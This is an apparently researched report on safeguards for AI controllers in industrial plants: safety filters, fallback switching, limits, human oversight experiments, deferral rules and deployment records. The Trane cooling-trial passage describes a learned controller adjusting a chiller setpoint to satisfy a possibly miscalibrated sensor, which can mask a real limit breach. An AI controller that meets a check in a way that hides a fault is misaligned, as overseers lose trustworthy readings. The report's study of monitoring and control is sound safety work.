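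In the tank that overflows at 20 cm above target, the number can be the remaining headroom. Suppose the filter lets each command use at most half of it. At 12 cm above target, the headroom is 8 cm, so the level may rise by 4 cm. If the twin predicts that each unit of inflow raises the level by 1 cm, the filter passes a command from the AI controller for 3 units unchanged but reduces a command for 6 units to 4.

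With the new valve, 4 units raise the level by 10 cm to 22 cm and the tank overflows, even though the filter calculated correctly. In general, a filter that lets the level rise by a fraction γ of the headroom per step prevents overflow only while the valve's true effect is less than 1/γ times the twin's estimate. Allowing a quarter of the headroom instead of half would raise the tolerated error from twofold to fourfold, but the tank would fill more slowly near the limit. This margin explains how the filter in the obstacle-avoidance tests described earlier could prevent most unsafe runs even though its own models were outdated.

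Jäger and colleagues list other drawbacks. Near the limit, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and motors. In complicated plants, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may finish too late or find no safe command among those permitted. A plant with a filter therefore still needs a fallback for when the filter can't produce a safe command in time.

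Blending is another alternative to an abrupt switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. This avoids a jump when the AI controller has a valve at 60% and the fallback would set it to 40%. But an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger and colleagues add that it is difficult to prove that mixed controllers are stable.

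### Limits on how far and how fast

Where the AI controller only sets targets for simpler regulators, engineers can restrict those targets. Suppose the AI may move the temperature setpoint of the cooled tank only between 77 °C and 83 °C, and by no more than 0.1 °C a minute. The harm before an alarm is then at most

change in setpoint = maximum rate × detection delay

With a ten-minute delay, a bad decision can move the setpoint by 1 °C. With the 139-minute delay that the CUSUM chart needed for a small shift, the rate limit alone would allow almost 14 °C, so the fixed range has to keep the setpoint within 3 °C of its normal 80 °C. The fixed range also stops a long series of small steps in the wrong direction that each look harmless.

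These limits don't depend on the twin, but they apply to the measured temperature. If the thermometer reads 1 °C low, the limits allow a true range of 78 °C to 84 °C. A rate limit also slows the AI controller when it is right to make a quick change. If one direction is safer, such as towards a lower temperature in this tank, engineers can allow faster moves in that direction.

### Reducing operation in steps

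A drift alarm often doesn't reveal its cause, and shutting down the plant for a false alarm would be expensive. If each alarm switches the plant to a fallback for an hour, one CUSUM chart that gives a false alarm every 465 minutes on average will keep the plant under the fallback about 11% of the time. If the fallback produces 10% less, the plant loses about 1% of its output. With 100 such charts, the AI would hardly ever control the plant. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by switching immediately only when a fixed safety limit is crossed and responding to drift alarms with a milder step.

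| Step | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The AI controller recommends actions, and an operator decides | The operator may accept bad advice or respond too slowly |
| Reduced load | The plant produces less and runs further from its limits | The AI controller may be less accurate at an unfamiliar load |
| Manual control | Operators set the targets, and simple regulators hold them | Operators may be out of practice or misled by the same sensor |
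| Shutdown | Trips or operators stop the process | Stopping and restarting can be dangerous in themselves |

Reducing the load leaves more time to respond to a fault. At full load, the reaction alone would heat the cooled tank by 2 °C a minute. If the cooling failed completely at 80 °C, the tank would reach a 90 °C trip point in five minutes at full load and ten at half load.

Some systems cannot safely stop right away. A flying drone falls if its motors stop, a balanced pendulum tips over without control, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. For these systems, the last fallback must be either a controller that keeps working, such as the one that balanced Nesti's pendulum, or a controlled route to a state where stopping is safe.

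In *Remote Run-Time Failure Detection and Recovery Control For Quadcopters*, Shahsavari, Rabah and colleagues (2021) simulated such a fallback for a drone that loses one of its four motors. Simple on-board controllers fly the drone while a digital twin on a remote computer monitors the motor speeds. When the twin detects a failure, it sends the controllers new settings and a landing path. The drone shuts off the motor opposite the failed one to stay level, then spins as it descends on the remaining two. In the reported simulation, the twin detected the failure in 26 milliseconds and the drone landed under control.

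In this design, the drone relies on the twin to recover from a broken motor. The researchers did not test a failure of the twin or its radio link. If the link failed along with the motor, the on-board controllers would keep their settings for four motors. A false alarm could also end a normal flight, because the remote system treats every abnormality as a complete motor failure and lands the drone at once. In tests on simulated data, about 7% of the readings that the detector classed as failures came from normal flight. The researchers moved detection off the drone to save weight, so giving the drone an independent fallback would add back some of that weight.

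A bottling line in Ecuador has the safer arrangement, in which an industrial controller close to the machines keeps authority over them. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study published on 26 September 2026 in which researchers connected a virtual bottling system to working equipment. Operators sent commands through the twin, and the system completed 99 of 100 command cycles, taking an average of 302 milliseconds from the request to the display of the machine's new state.

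That is quick enough for an operator, but it equals about six control periods of the wheeled robot, so a twin with this delay would be a poor place to run an emergency switching rule. The test ran only 100 cycles, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. It measured communication, and people chose the commands, so it provides no evidence about an AI controller with a drifted model. It does show that a twin can help run a machine without having final control over it.

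*The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argues for this arrangement in general. Industrial controllers have traditionally kept their safety rules on site, so a lost network connection didn't affect those rules. Many newer AI systems make decisions on site but depend on a remote computer to enforce limits and record decisions. A connection that works 99.9% of the time can still be down for almost nine hours a year, during which the AI may continue without its limits.

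### Returning control to the AI

Switching back too early can be as dangerous as switching too late. NSPE describes an accident at an Australian coal mine in 2023, after driverless trucks lost contact with their central system. During the outage, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. While the operator was going to get back in, the link returned, and a truck started up, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The restored link showed that the truck could receive instructions again, but not that the area around it was clear.

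Simplex systems usually return control when the plant is well inside the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues waited until the pendulum's index had fallen from 1 to 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from perfect balance, 0.1 is about a third of the way to the boundary. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. Jäger and colleagues varied a similar gap in the robot simulations and found no systematic effect, which they attribute to a return region that was already well inside the recoverable one.

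A gap of this kind is enough after a passing disturbance, such as a push, but not after drift. Suppose the tank with the new valve returns to AI control whenever the deviation falls below 1 cm. The fallback achieves this within three steps, but the AI controller still has the wrong estimate of the valve, so the deviation grows until the fallback takes over again. With the threshold of 5.9 cm and the two-step takeover, this cycle repeats every 9 to 12 steps. The tank never overflows, but its level keeps swinging 14 to 17 cm away from the target and the valve wears out. The return rule needs to require evidence about the model as well as the plant, for example that an updated twin has correctly predicted the effect of several valve movements.

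*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. The paper presents a version that retrains the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action, then lets it take control again. The paper applies this version to a rover in a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining deals with the cause of the switch if the controller was at fault, but not if a sensor was.

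Operators can also bring the AI back through the same stages they used to remove it. It could first give advice while the fallback runs the plant, then control a narrow range at reduced load, and regain its full range only after its predictions have stayed accurate there. Requiring an engineer to investigate after, for example, three returns in a day would expose the cycling described above. Plants that share a grid or a water main should stagger their returns. The data centres that all left the grid at the third voltage dip were each following a sensible rule, but if they all used the same rule for coming back, they could cause a second disturbance.

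## Experiments on people: do operators pause when something looks wrong?

Most fallback arrangements rely on a person to take over from the AI controller, approve its return or shut the plant down. This works only if the person notices that something is wrong and acts. In experiments, people notice most problems when they do a task themselves but miss many more when they watch a machine do it. They also often follow the machine's advice even when accurate gauges contradict it.

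### The case for human suspicion

An engineer on shift has information that the twin lacks. The engineer may know that a crew cleaned the cooling jacket yesterday, or may hear an odd sound from a pump that has no vibration sensor, and a colleague may have heard the same sound before. The engineer can also stop work on a suspicion that nobody could prove. A controller chooses an action at every cycle, even if that action is to leave the valve where it is. It can signal uncertainty only if its designers have given it that option.

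Many industrial sites have rules that support this kind of caution. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe without first proving the danger. In nuclear plants, conservative decision-making means that a crew with conflicting readings assumes the more dangerous explanation and moves the plant to a safe state. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a wider culture of distrusting new technology, building in a lot of redundancy and keeping a person as the last resort. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect people to keep at least a supervisory role in nuclear plants as AI takes on more control.

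These rules give people permission to pause, but someone first has to see a reason to. Most of the experiments test whether they do.

### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to operate a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. They had to catch any fault that the software missed.

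*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had ten seconds to respond to each one that the software missed. For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of this group, and 9 for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels. The researchers warned all participants that the software was not completely reliable.

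The two groups began at a similar level, but the group with unchanging software was significantly worse in every block after the first. The group with changing software was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The group with unchanging software then improved, but never caught up with the other group.

Surprisingly, the accuracy of the unchanging software made no difference. People whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable, but they still overlooked many of those faults. The software's consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy. A twin that has behaved the same way for months is more like the unchanging software, although it would fail much less often than the software in the experiment.

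The participants were able to spot the faults, since both groups had detected most of them when monitoring by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected the software's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. They did worse when other work competed for their attention, as it usually does in a control room.

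Another experiment in the 1992 report tested something closer to drift. The software took over one task at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly, for example by letting the steering target drift slowly off centre. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these deviations in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures come from groups of six people and rely on memory, so they may understate what participants noticed at the time. Still, the rate was lowest for fuel management, the most complex of the three tasks, and a plant's twin usually manages something more complex than that.

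### Following wrong advice

People make an omission error when they miss a fault because no alarm sounded, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

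| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 at which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students did better overall, with about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid is worth having if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it does more harm than good if a mistake on those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake elsewhere. Mistakes caused by drift could easily exceed that ratio in a plant, because an ordinary mistake may waste some energy, while a mistake based on wrong information about the plant can lead to others.

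The aided students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind trust does not explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

Fast button-pressing tasks leave little time for thought, so a simulated process plant is a better test. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system that controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a space capsule. When a fault occurs, an automated aid diagnoses the cause. The operator can verify the diagnosis by clicking to open two to four displays, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The clicks show the researchers what each person checked before accepting the diagnosis.

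Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments with this kind of system, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Each experiment had only 24 participants, so neither percentage is precise. Most of these participants had not opened all the displays they needed, but a minority had opened them all and still accepted the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues suggest, based on their own experiments, three ways an operator might come to follow an aid's wrong advice. The operator may not check the advice fully, may notice a contradictory reading but trust the aid anyway, or may look at the reading without taking it in. Requiring operators to open the displays addresses only incomplete checking.

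Another result from Skitka suggests that incomplete checking is the main problem. In written scenarios, students read what a computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how reliable each was. With both sources in front of them, they did not generally prefer the computer. An AI controller's display could therefore pair each recommendation with the measurement that most contradicts it, so the operator doesn't have to search for it. However, the scenarios did not test such a display, and choosing between two sentences is much easier than running a plant.

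### Colleagues, reminders and training

One argument for relying on human suspicion is that an operator can consult a colleague. Skitka tested a limited version of this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. The second person was also busy with multiplication problems and had no experience of the system. The experiment therefore shows that a second person may add little when busy with other work, but it does not test whether a worried operator benefits from asking an expert.

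Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, nor did telling students that they must check. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with standard training, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Experiencing an aid's failures can also make people more careful, but they may only become more careful about the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some participants practice with an aid that failed to raise alarms, and only told the others that failures could happen. The first group watched for missed alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often. In the other early experiment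 on the simulated plant, by contrast, participants who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly.

Operators who have practised only with a crashed twin may be unprepared for one that runs normally but gives believable, wrong forecasts. Instructors could prepare them by changing a parameter in a training simulator, such as the cooling effect of the tank's jacket, without telling them.

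### Do professionals do better?

Students with an hour's training might behave differently from people who have run a plant for twenty years. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that experts are also susceptible to complacency and bias, and that practice, instructions and teamwork do not reliably prevent the resulting errors.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice improved their decisions considerably. Wrong advice made them worse than having no aid, mainly because pilots followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This is evidence against the idea that an expert will trust an odd sound or vibration over a computer. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing.

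A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation found a similar pattern. More automation generally went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34). The drop in performance after a failure seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. On this evidence, a twin that recommends setpoints is riskier than one that only displays its estimate of the plant's state.

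Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, dispute whether this pattern holds for complex workplaces. They note that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that those four show no consistent trade-off. In their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation of the operators' procedures left routine performance and workload unchanged and improved the operators' awareness of the plant.

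Their criticism is fair, but their evidence is weakest on the question that matters for drift, which is how well people take over after the automation fails. Only one of the five studies of non-students in their comparison, a study of air traffic controllers, has a result for this, and it found no effect. The nuclear study has none, so we can't tell from it whether the operators would have coped with a failure. The scoring method also counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as zero, so it can miss real differences in small studies. The size of the trade-off for professionals in complex plants is still unknown.

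None of these experiments used a modern AI adviser. An AI supervisor that explains its reasoning might make its mistakes easier to catch or its wrong advice more persuasive. Mascherona and colleagues analyzed how a handover between AI and reactor operators could go wrong. In one scenario, a warning sign has already appeared, but the operator keeps watching for it instead of taking over. In others, the operator takes control without understanding the state of the plant, or starts to take over but does not finish. Only experiments with trained crews could show how common each of these failures is.

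### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose an operator does become suspicious. A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. Stop when

probability of drift × cost of acting wrongly > cost of stopping

If stopping costs $50,000 and acting on a drifted model would cause a $5 million accident, the threshold for stopping is a 1% chance that the model has drifted (50,000/5,000,000). An operator who is 98% sure that the twin is right should therefore stop. Under this rule a small doubt is often enough to justify stopping, but people tend to try to settle their doubts before they act.

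A weak clue can also justify a pause. If drift is present on one day in 1,000, and a certain sound from the pump is 20 times as likely on those days as on others, hearing the sound raises the probability of drift from 0.1% to about 2%. The operator is right to stop, even though they cannot prove there is drift and there probably is none.

The cost of acting wrongly should be an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If drift leads to the accident only one time in ten and otherwise does no harm, that cost is $500,000 and the threshold rises to 10%. If stopping has its own dangers, they should be added to the cost of stopping.

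Cheaper pauses have lower thresholds. With invented costs for the same $5 million accident, and assuming that each pause would prevent it:

| Pause | Cost | Pause if the probability of drift is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the setpoint for ten minutes and read a second gauge | $500 | 0.01% |
| Run at reduced load while an engineer investigates | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Stop the plant | $50,000 | 1% |

If a brief check detects existing drift only half the time, the threshold for running one doubles to 0.02%, still far below the threshold for a full stop. Operators whose only options are "continue" or "shut down" therefore have to wait for much stronger evidence than they would need for a brief check.

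Safety law can lower the threshold further. Mascherona and colleagues explain that British operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a plant applied the same reasoning to pauses and weighted prevented harm ten times as heavily as usual, the threshold for a full stop would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

One of Skitka's scenarios comes close to testing the rule. Sixty-one students imagined they were in charge of a nuclear reactor. Either the computer or the gauges indicated overheating, while the other indicated no problem. Judging from the average scores, students chose to shut down the reactor in a little over two thirds of cases, whichever source gave the warning. They were more likely to shut it down when overheating could release radioactivity.

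Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, because students sometimes followed the less reliable source. But that can be the right choice under the pause rule. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and warns of overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If overheating and normal running were equally likely beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the probability of overheating is about 31%, which is high enough to justify a shutdown at the costs above. If overheating was a one-in-1,000 event, the probability is only about 0.04%, and the reactor should keep running. The scenario did not say how common overheating was, so there was no single right answer. The students also faced no consequences for a shutdown, unlike a supervisor who has to explain lost production.

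### Can a machine follow the same rule?

The pause rule takes one multiplication and one comparison, so a controller could apply it at every cycle, unaffected by fatigue or fear of looking foolish. Some systems already do something similar; the reactor adviser NAMAC orders a shutdown when conditions fall outside its training data. Machine learning researchers call it abstaining when a model declines to answer and deferring when it passes the case to a person.

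Goldfarb and colleagues built deferral into their reactor maintenance twins under the name "humble AI". To find signs of trouble, their methods compare the inputs with the training data, compare the network's internal representation of a case with those from training, and measure the output's uncertainty. The researchers used a cost model to estimate that this approach could save up to 38% of a plant's fixed operating and maintenance costs.

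Those twins diagnose equipment such as condensers and control rod drives. A diagnosis can wait an hour for an expert, but a valve must still be controlled while the controller defers, so the control loop needs a fallback controller or a safe holding position.

The rule also needs the model's probabilities to be calibrated, which means that drift is present on about 1% of the occasions when the model gives it a 1% probability. Calibration is hard to verify for rare events. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 independent occasions without drift. Most plants would take years to collect them and would change in the meantime.

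Drift can also undermine the calibration that the rule depends on. Conformal prediction, one of the methods Goldfarb and colleagues used, sets a range around each forecast based on the size of the model's past errors. If 90% of the tank twin's errors were below 0.82 °C while the jacket was clean, the method gives every forecast a range of ±0.82 °C. Once fouling moves the average error to 0.5 °C, only about 74% of readings fall inside that range, but it is still labeled as a 90% range. Engineers can count the readings that fall outside it as another way to detect drift, but this also involves a delay.

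A controller and an engineer can both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree about the probability of drift, because they have different information. In the example of the noisy pump, a controller without a microphone would put the probability at 0.1% and carry on, while the engineer who heard the sound would put it at 2% and stop. To bring the two estimates closer together, engineers could connect the controller to the maintenance log and to more sensors. They could also give operators a button that raises the controller's estimate without requiring them to give a reason.

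How often a controller defers affects the operator who reviews its decisions. Ten controllers that each make a decision every minute and defer 1% of the time would send an operator 144 cases a day, or one every ten minutes. If nearly all of them were harmless, the operator might start approving them without looking. If a controller deferred only once a year, the operator would have little practice at reviewing its decisions. The cases would also tend to arrive in clusters, because a model that is uncertain at one moment is usually still uncertain at the next. The operator would therefore have the least time to think when the plant was behaving strangely.

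## What operating records, engineers' accounts and official guidance show

Companies have run plants with model-based controllers since about 1980, and with learned ones since the late 2010s. These plants have real wear and sensors, and operators who have to keep production going, which the simulations lacked. But most published accounts come from the companies that built, sold or bought the controllers, and few include the number of failures.

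### Four decades of model predictive control

Of the controllers that resemble twin-based ones, industrial model predictive controllers have the longest record. They plan with a model that engineers have fitted to one particular process. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and two colleagues, reports that their performance declines as raw materials vary, instruments and equipment degrade, and managers change how they run the plant. The four worked for Honeywell, which sells such controllers, Saudi Aramco, which uses them, and the University of British Columbia.

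In a 2010 Japanese survey, 33% of users called responding to controller deterioration a major problem. The survey is now 16 years old, and the source that cites it doesn't give the number of respondents. It also measured how many users were worried rather than how many controllers had deteriorated.

Trade sources give the same causes. *Advanced Control Solutions That Maintain Control Effectively and Efficiently*, from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, says that a new controller usually performs as expected at first, but its model error grows as equipment ages and facilities change. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* adds that faulty instruments lead plants to turn off part or all of an advanced controller. It also says that most of the financial benefit comes from running closer to the plant's limits. Operating there leaves the least room to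 correct for a model error.

Repairing an industrial model takes more work than the automatic updates described earlier. Engineers usually run an experiment on the plant and fit a new model to the results, but the experiments that give the best data are also the most likely to push the process beyond its limits. An expert often builds the first model, but someone who rarely uses the software has to update it later. Many engineers therefore choose a model with only three numbers: how far the output eventually moves, how long it takes to start moving, and how quickly it then moves. They accept some mismatch from the start so that a non-specialist can check the model, which is not possible with a neural network.

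Drift can also go unnoticed for a long time. Forbes and colleagues set out a monitoring scheme in which operations staff check basic indicators daily or weekly, but engineers examine the controller's core technology only monthly or quarterly. A model error that doesn't change the basic indicators could therefore go unexamined for three months.

### Why operators switch controllers off

One of the daily indicators is the service factor, the share of time a controller is switched on. A falling service factor may indicate drift, but operators also turn off controllers that are working well.

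Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine in which two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate controllers would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second where it was. The predictive controller lets the first moisture go below target so that the second can get closer. An operator used to separate controllers may think the predictive controller has overreacted and turn it off for the rest of the shift. Other operators hand all responsibility to the controller, much like the students who felt that the computer aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

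If one controller manages the whole process, turning it off removes predictive control everywhere, and engineers may struggle to find which part of its model has gone wrong. Using several smaller controllers reduces optimisation across the plant somewhat, but staff can turn one off and leave the others running.

Forbes and colleagues also found no standard way to monitor or compare these controllers, even among users of the same software in one company. So although the industry has decades of experience with ageing models, it has no agreed measure for calculating how often they fail.

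### Cooling Google's data centres

Google began using machine learning to advise its data centre operators in 2016. The figure in the title of Evans and Gao's *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) made the project famous. Operators at first carried out the recommendations by hand, but they found that this took too much effort.

By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe how it worked in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain and picks the most efficient one that meets its safety limits. It sends that combination to the data centre,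 where the local control system checks it against its own limits.

That local check is one of eight safeguards. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can leave AI control at any time. The designers also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, which gives up some savings for safety.

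Savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, and Gamble and Gao attribute this to the growing amount of data. They compared the centres' performance before and after the AI took over, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the gain. Both worked for the companies that built the system, and their account contains no record of drift or of how often operators took back control.

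Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that the industry still cites Google's 2016 result, and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, examined 28 studies of data centre control. Eighteen tested their controllers only in simulation, and five tested them on physical hardware or in a working facility. A single reader classified the studies from their abstracts, so a few may be in the wrong group. One review they cite found claimed savings from machine learning ranging from 2% to 89%. They also cite a field observation that learned cooling control got worse as conditions changed, but do not give the size of the effect.

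### Three months in two other buildings

A later trial by DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane gives a much fuller picture of drift. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller for three months at each of two sites (a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic). Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities 15 minutes ahead, and the team retrained them every day. The networks did much the same job as a digital twin, although they contained no physics.

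This comparison was stronger than Google's because the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days, and the team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller on the campus and 13% less in the other building, and it stayed within its limits about as often.

Luo and colleagues recorded several kinds of drift. Deposits and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drifted out of calibration, and one recalibration made the readings jump. Several times during the trial, engineers also changed the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment.

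In one case the AI learned to work around a miscalibrated sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45 °F. The AI set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F there. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which assumes the pipe sensor is accurate. If it reads 2 °F too low, the water is actually at 47 °F, above the limit, and the AI's adjustment hides the fault.

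The correction could also become an error once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, because a setting of 47 °F would then deliver water at 47 °F. Daily retraining might not fix this quickly, since the team retrained the AI on all its past data. With the AI in charge every other day, the newest day would make up only about 2% of that data after three months.

The trial also confirms, on real equipment, that data from a well-controlled plant may not show how the plant responds to control actions. Trane's conventional controller followed fixed rules and often repeated the same actions, so networks trained on its records made predictions that did not depend on the actions. These predictions were still accurate, because the state of the building was enough to predict what usually happened next, but they were useless for choosing between actions.

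The team dealt with this in three ways. Engineers wrote tests of what a sound model should predict, for example that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. They cut the number of inputs, accepting a larger average prediction error if the model then responded properly to actions. They also trained only on data from the AI, which took exploratory actions about 5% of the time, and discarded the conventional controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it.

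### What made the AI hand back control

The conventional controller ran both buildings by default, and a Trane operator had to flip a switch to let the AI take over. The conventional controller automatically took back control if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand if it was uncomfortable with the AI's recommendations.

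Some of these exits had causes other than an outdated model. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules. Some of the rules conflicted, which left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the conventional controller broke them too. The engineers found other problems, such as faulty sensor data, only by watching the AI closely or after it had lost control.

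Luo and colleagues describe these causes without counting them, so their paper can't show what share of the exits came from drift. It also can't show how much the daily retraining helped. Savings rose during the trial, but the team gives more data, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons. Testing each safeguard separately would have meant running two versions side by side for a long time, which the team judged infeasible because conditions kept changing.

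*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting deployment. The researchers all worked for the three companies involved, but they list what went wrong, which makes their paper more useful than most company reports.

### Keeping a building's twin in step

In 2026, Koo and Yoon tested a method for synchronising a digital twin with a building's heating and cooling system while the twin helps control it. According to Saad Saoud's summary of the study, better synchronisation reduced the twin's model error in a working control loop. The study is more relevant here than Google's system because it concerns an explicit digital twin in a real building.

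Two studies from 2025 suggest how accurate such twins can be. *Virtual in-situ calibration for digital twin-synchronized building operations* corrects sensors and models together in a working heating system and reports an average error of about 0.35 °C over a winter. *Nonintrusive in-situ modeling for unobserved virtual models* compares models of a building system over a full year. Correcting a physics-based model cut its typical error by 94%, from 0.592 to 0.034 m³ an hour.

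A year covers every season, which the Trane trial did not. But these figures measure how well the twins predict, and the simulated building showed that prediction errors and physical results can be only loosely connected. An average error of 0.35 °C could greatly affect a controller that switches at a fixed temperature but barely affect one that adjusts gradually.

### Four years in a chemical plant

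The longest reported run of a learned controller was at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In one distillation column, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed to do.

Yokogawa and staff at an ENEOS chemical plant built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement learning policy on it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The AI began moving the valves itself only after this review. It works within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return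 to the ordinary control system.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI first ran for 35 days in January and February 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The column used 40% less steam than under manual control, without product quality problems. In 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reported more than four years of operation without any problem caused by the model.

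The company's accounts differ on what happened to the model after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists robustness among the benefits and explains that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, however, reports that a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. Without a dated list of model versions, the four years could be evidence that the policy copes with a changed plant or that engineers maintained it well.

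During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, although they had the power to do so themselves, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. Sakura reports no manual takeover in that period, partly because of a decision to leave the AI running, which turned out well.

Four years without a failure is encouraging, but the record comes from only one column. If failures happen at random at a constant rate, four trouble-free years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. The task was also fairly forgiving. The AI moves two valves and keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff chose this task because it had a clear goal and good data.

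### What companies leave out

An interested party produced or sponsored each of these accounts. Yokogawa sells the controller at the ENEOS plant, hosted the conference where Sakura spoke, and sponsored the article about the talk. Google and DeepMind reported on their own system. Commercial interest can also lead companies to exaggerate drift. Yokogawa's warning about ageing models appears in an article promoting products that deal with them.

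Firms have little reason to publish their failures, since doing so can embarrass them, worry customers and invite legal claims. Published reports could therefore overstate how often learned controllers work. Suppose 100 plants try one, and it works at 70 but ends up switched off at the other 30. If 35 of the successful plants publish a report but only one of the unsuccessful ones does, the success rate in the published reports is 97%, compared with a true rate of 70%.

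Record length adds to this effect. A controller that operators abandon after three months cannot produce a four-year record, so the longest records come from the systems that worked best. Small failures are the least likely to appear in the records. Investigators look into explosions, but even a plant's own managers may not notice a model that wastes 3% of the plant's energy for a year.

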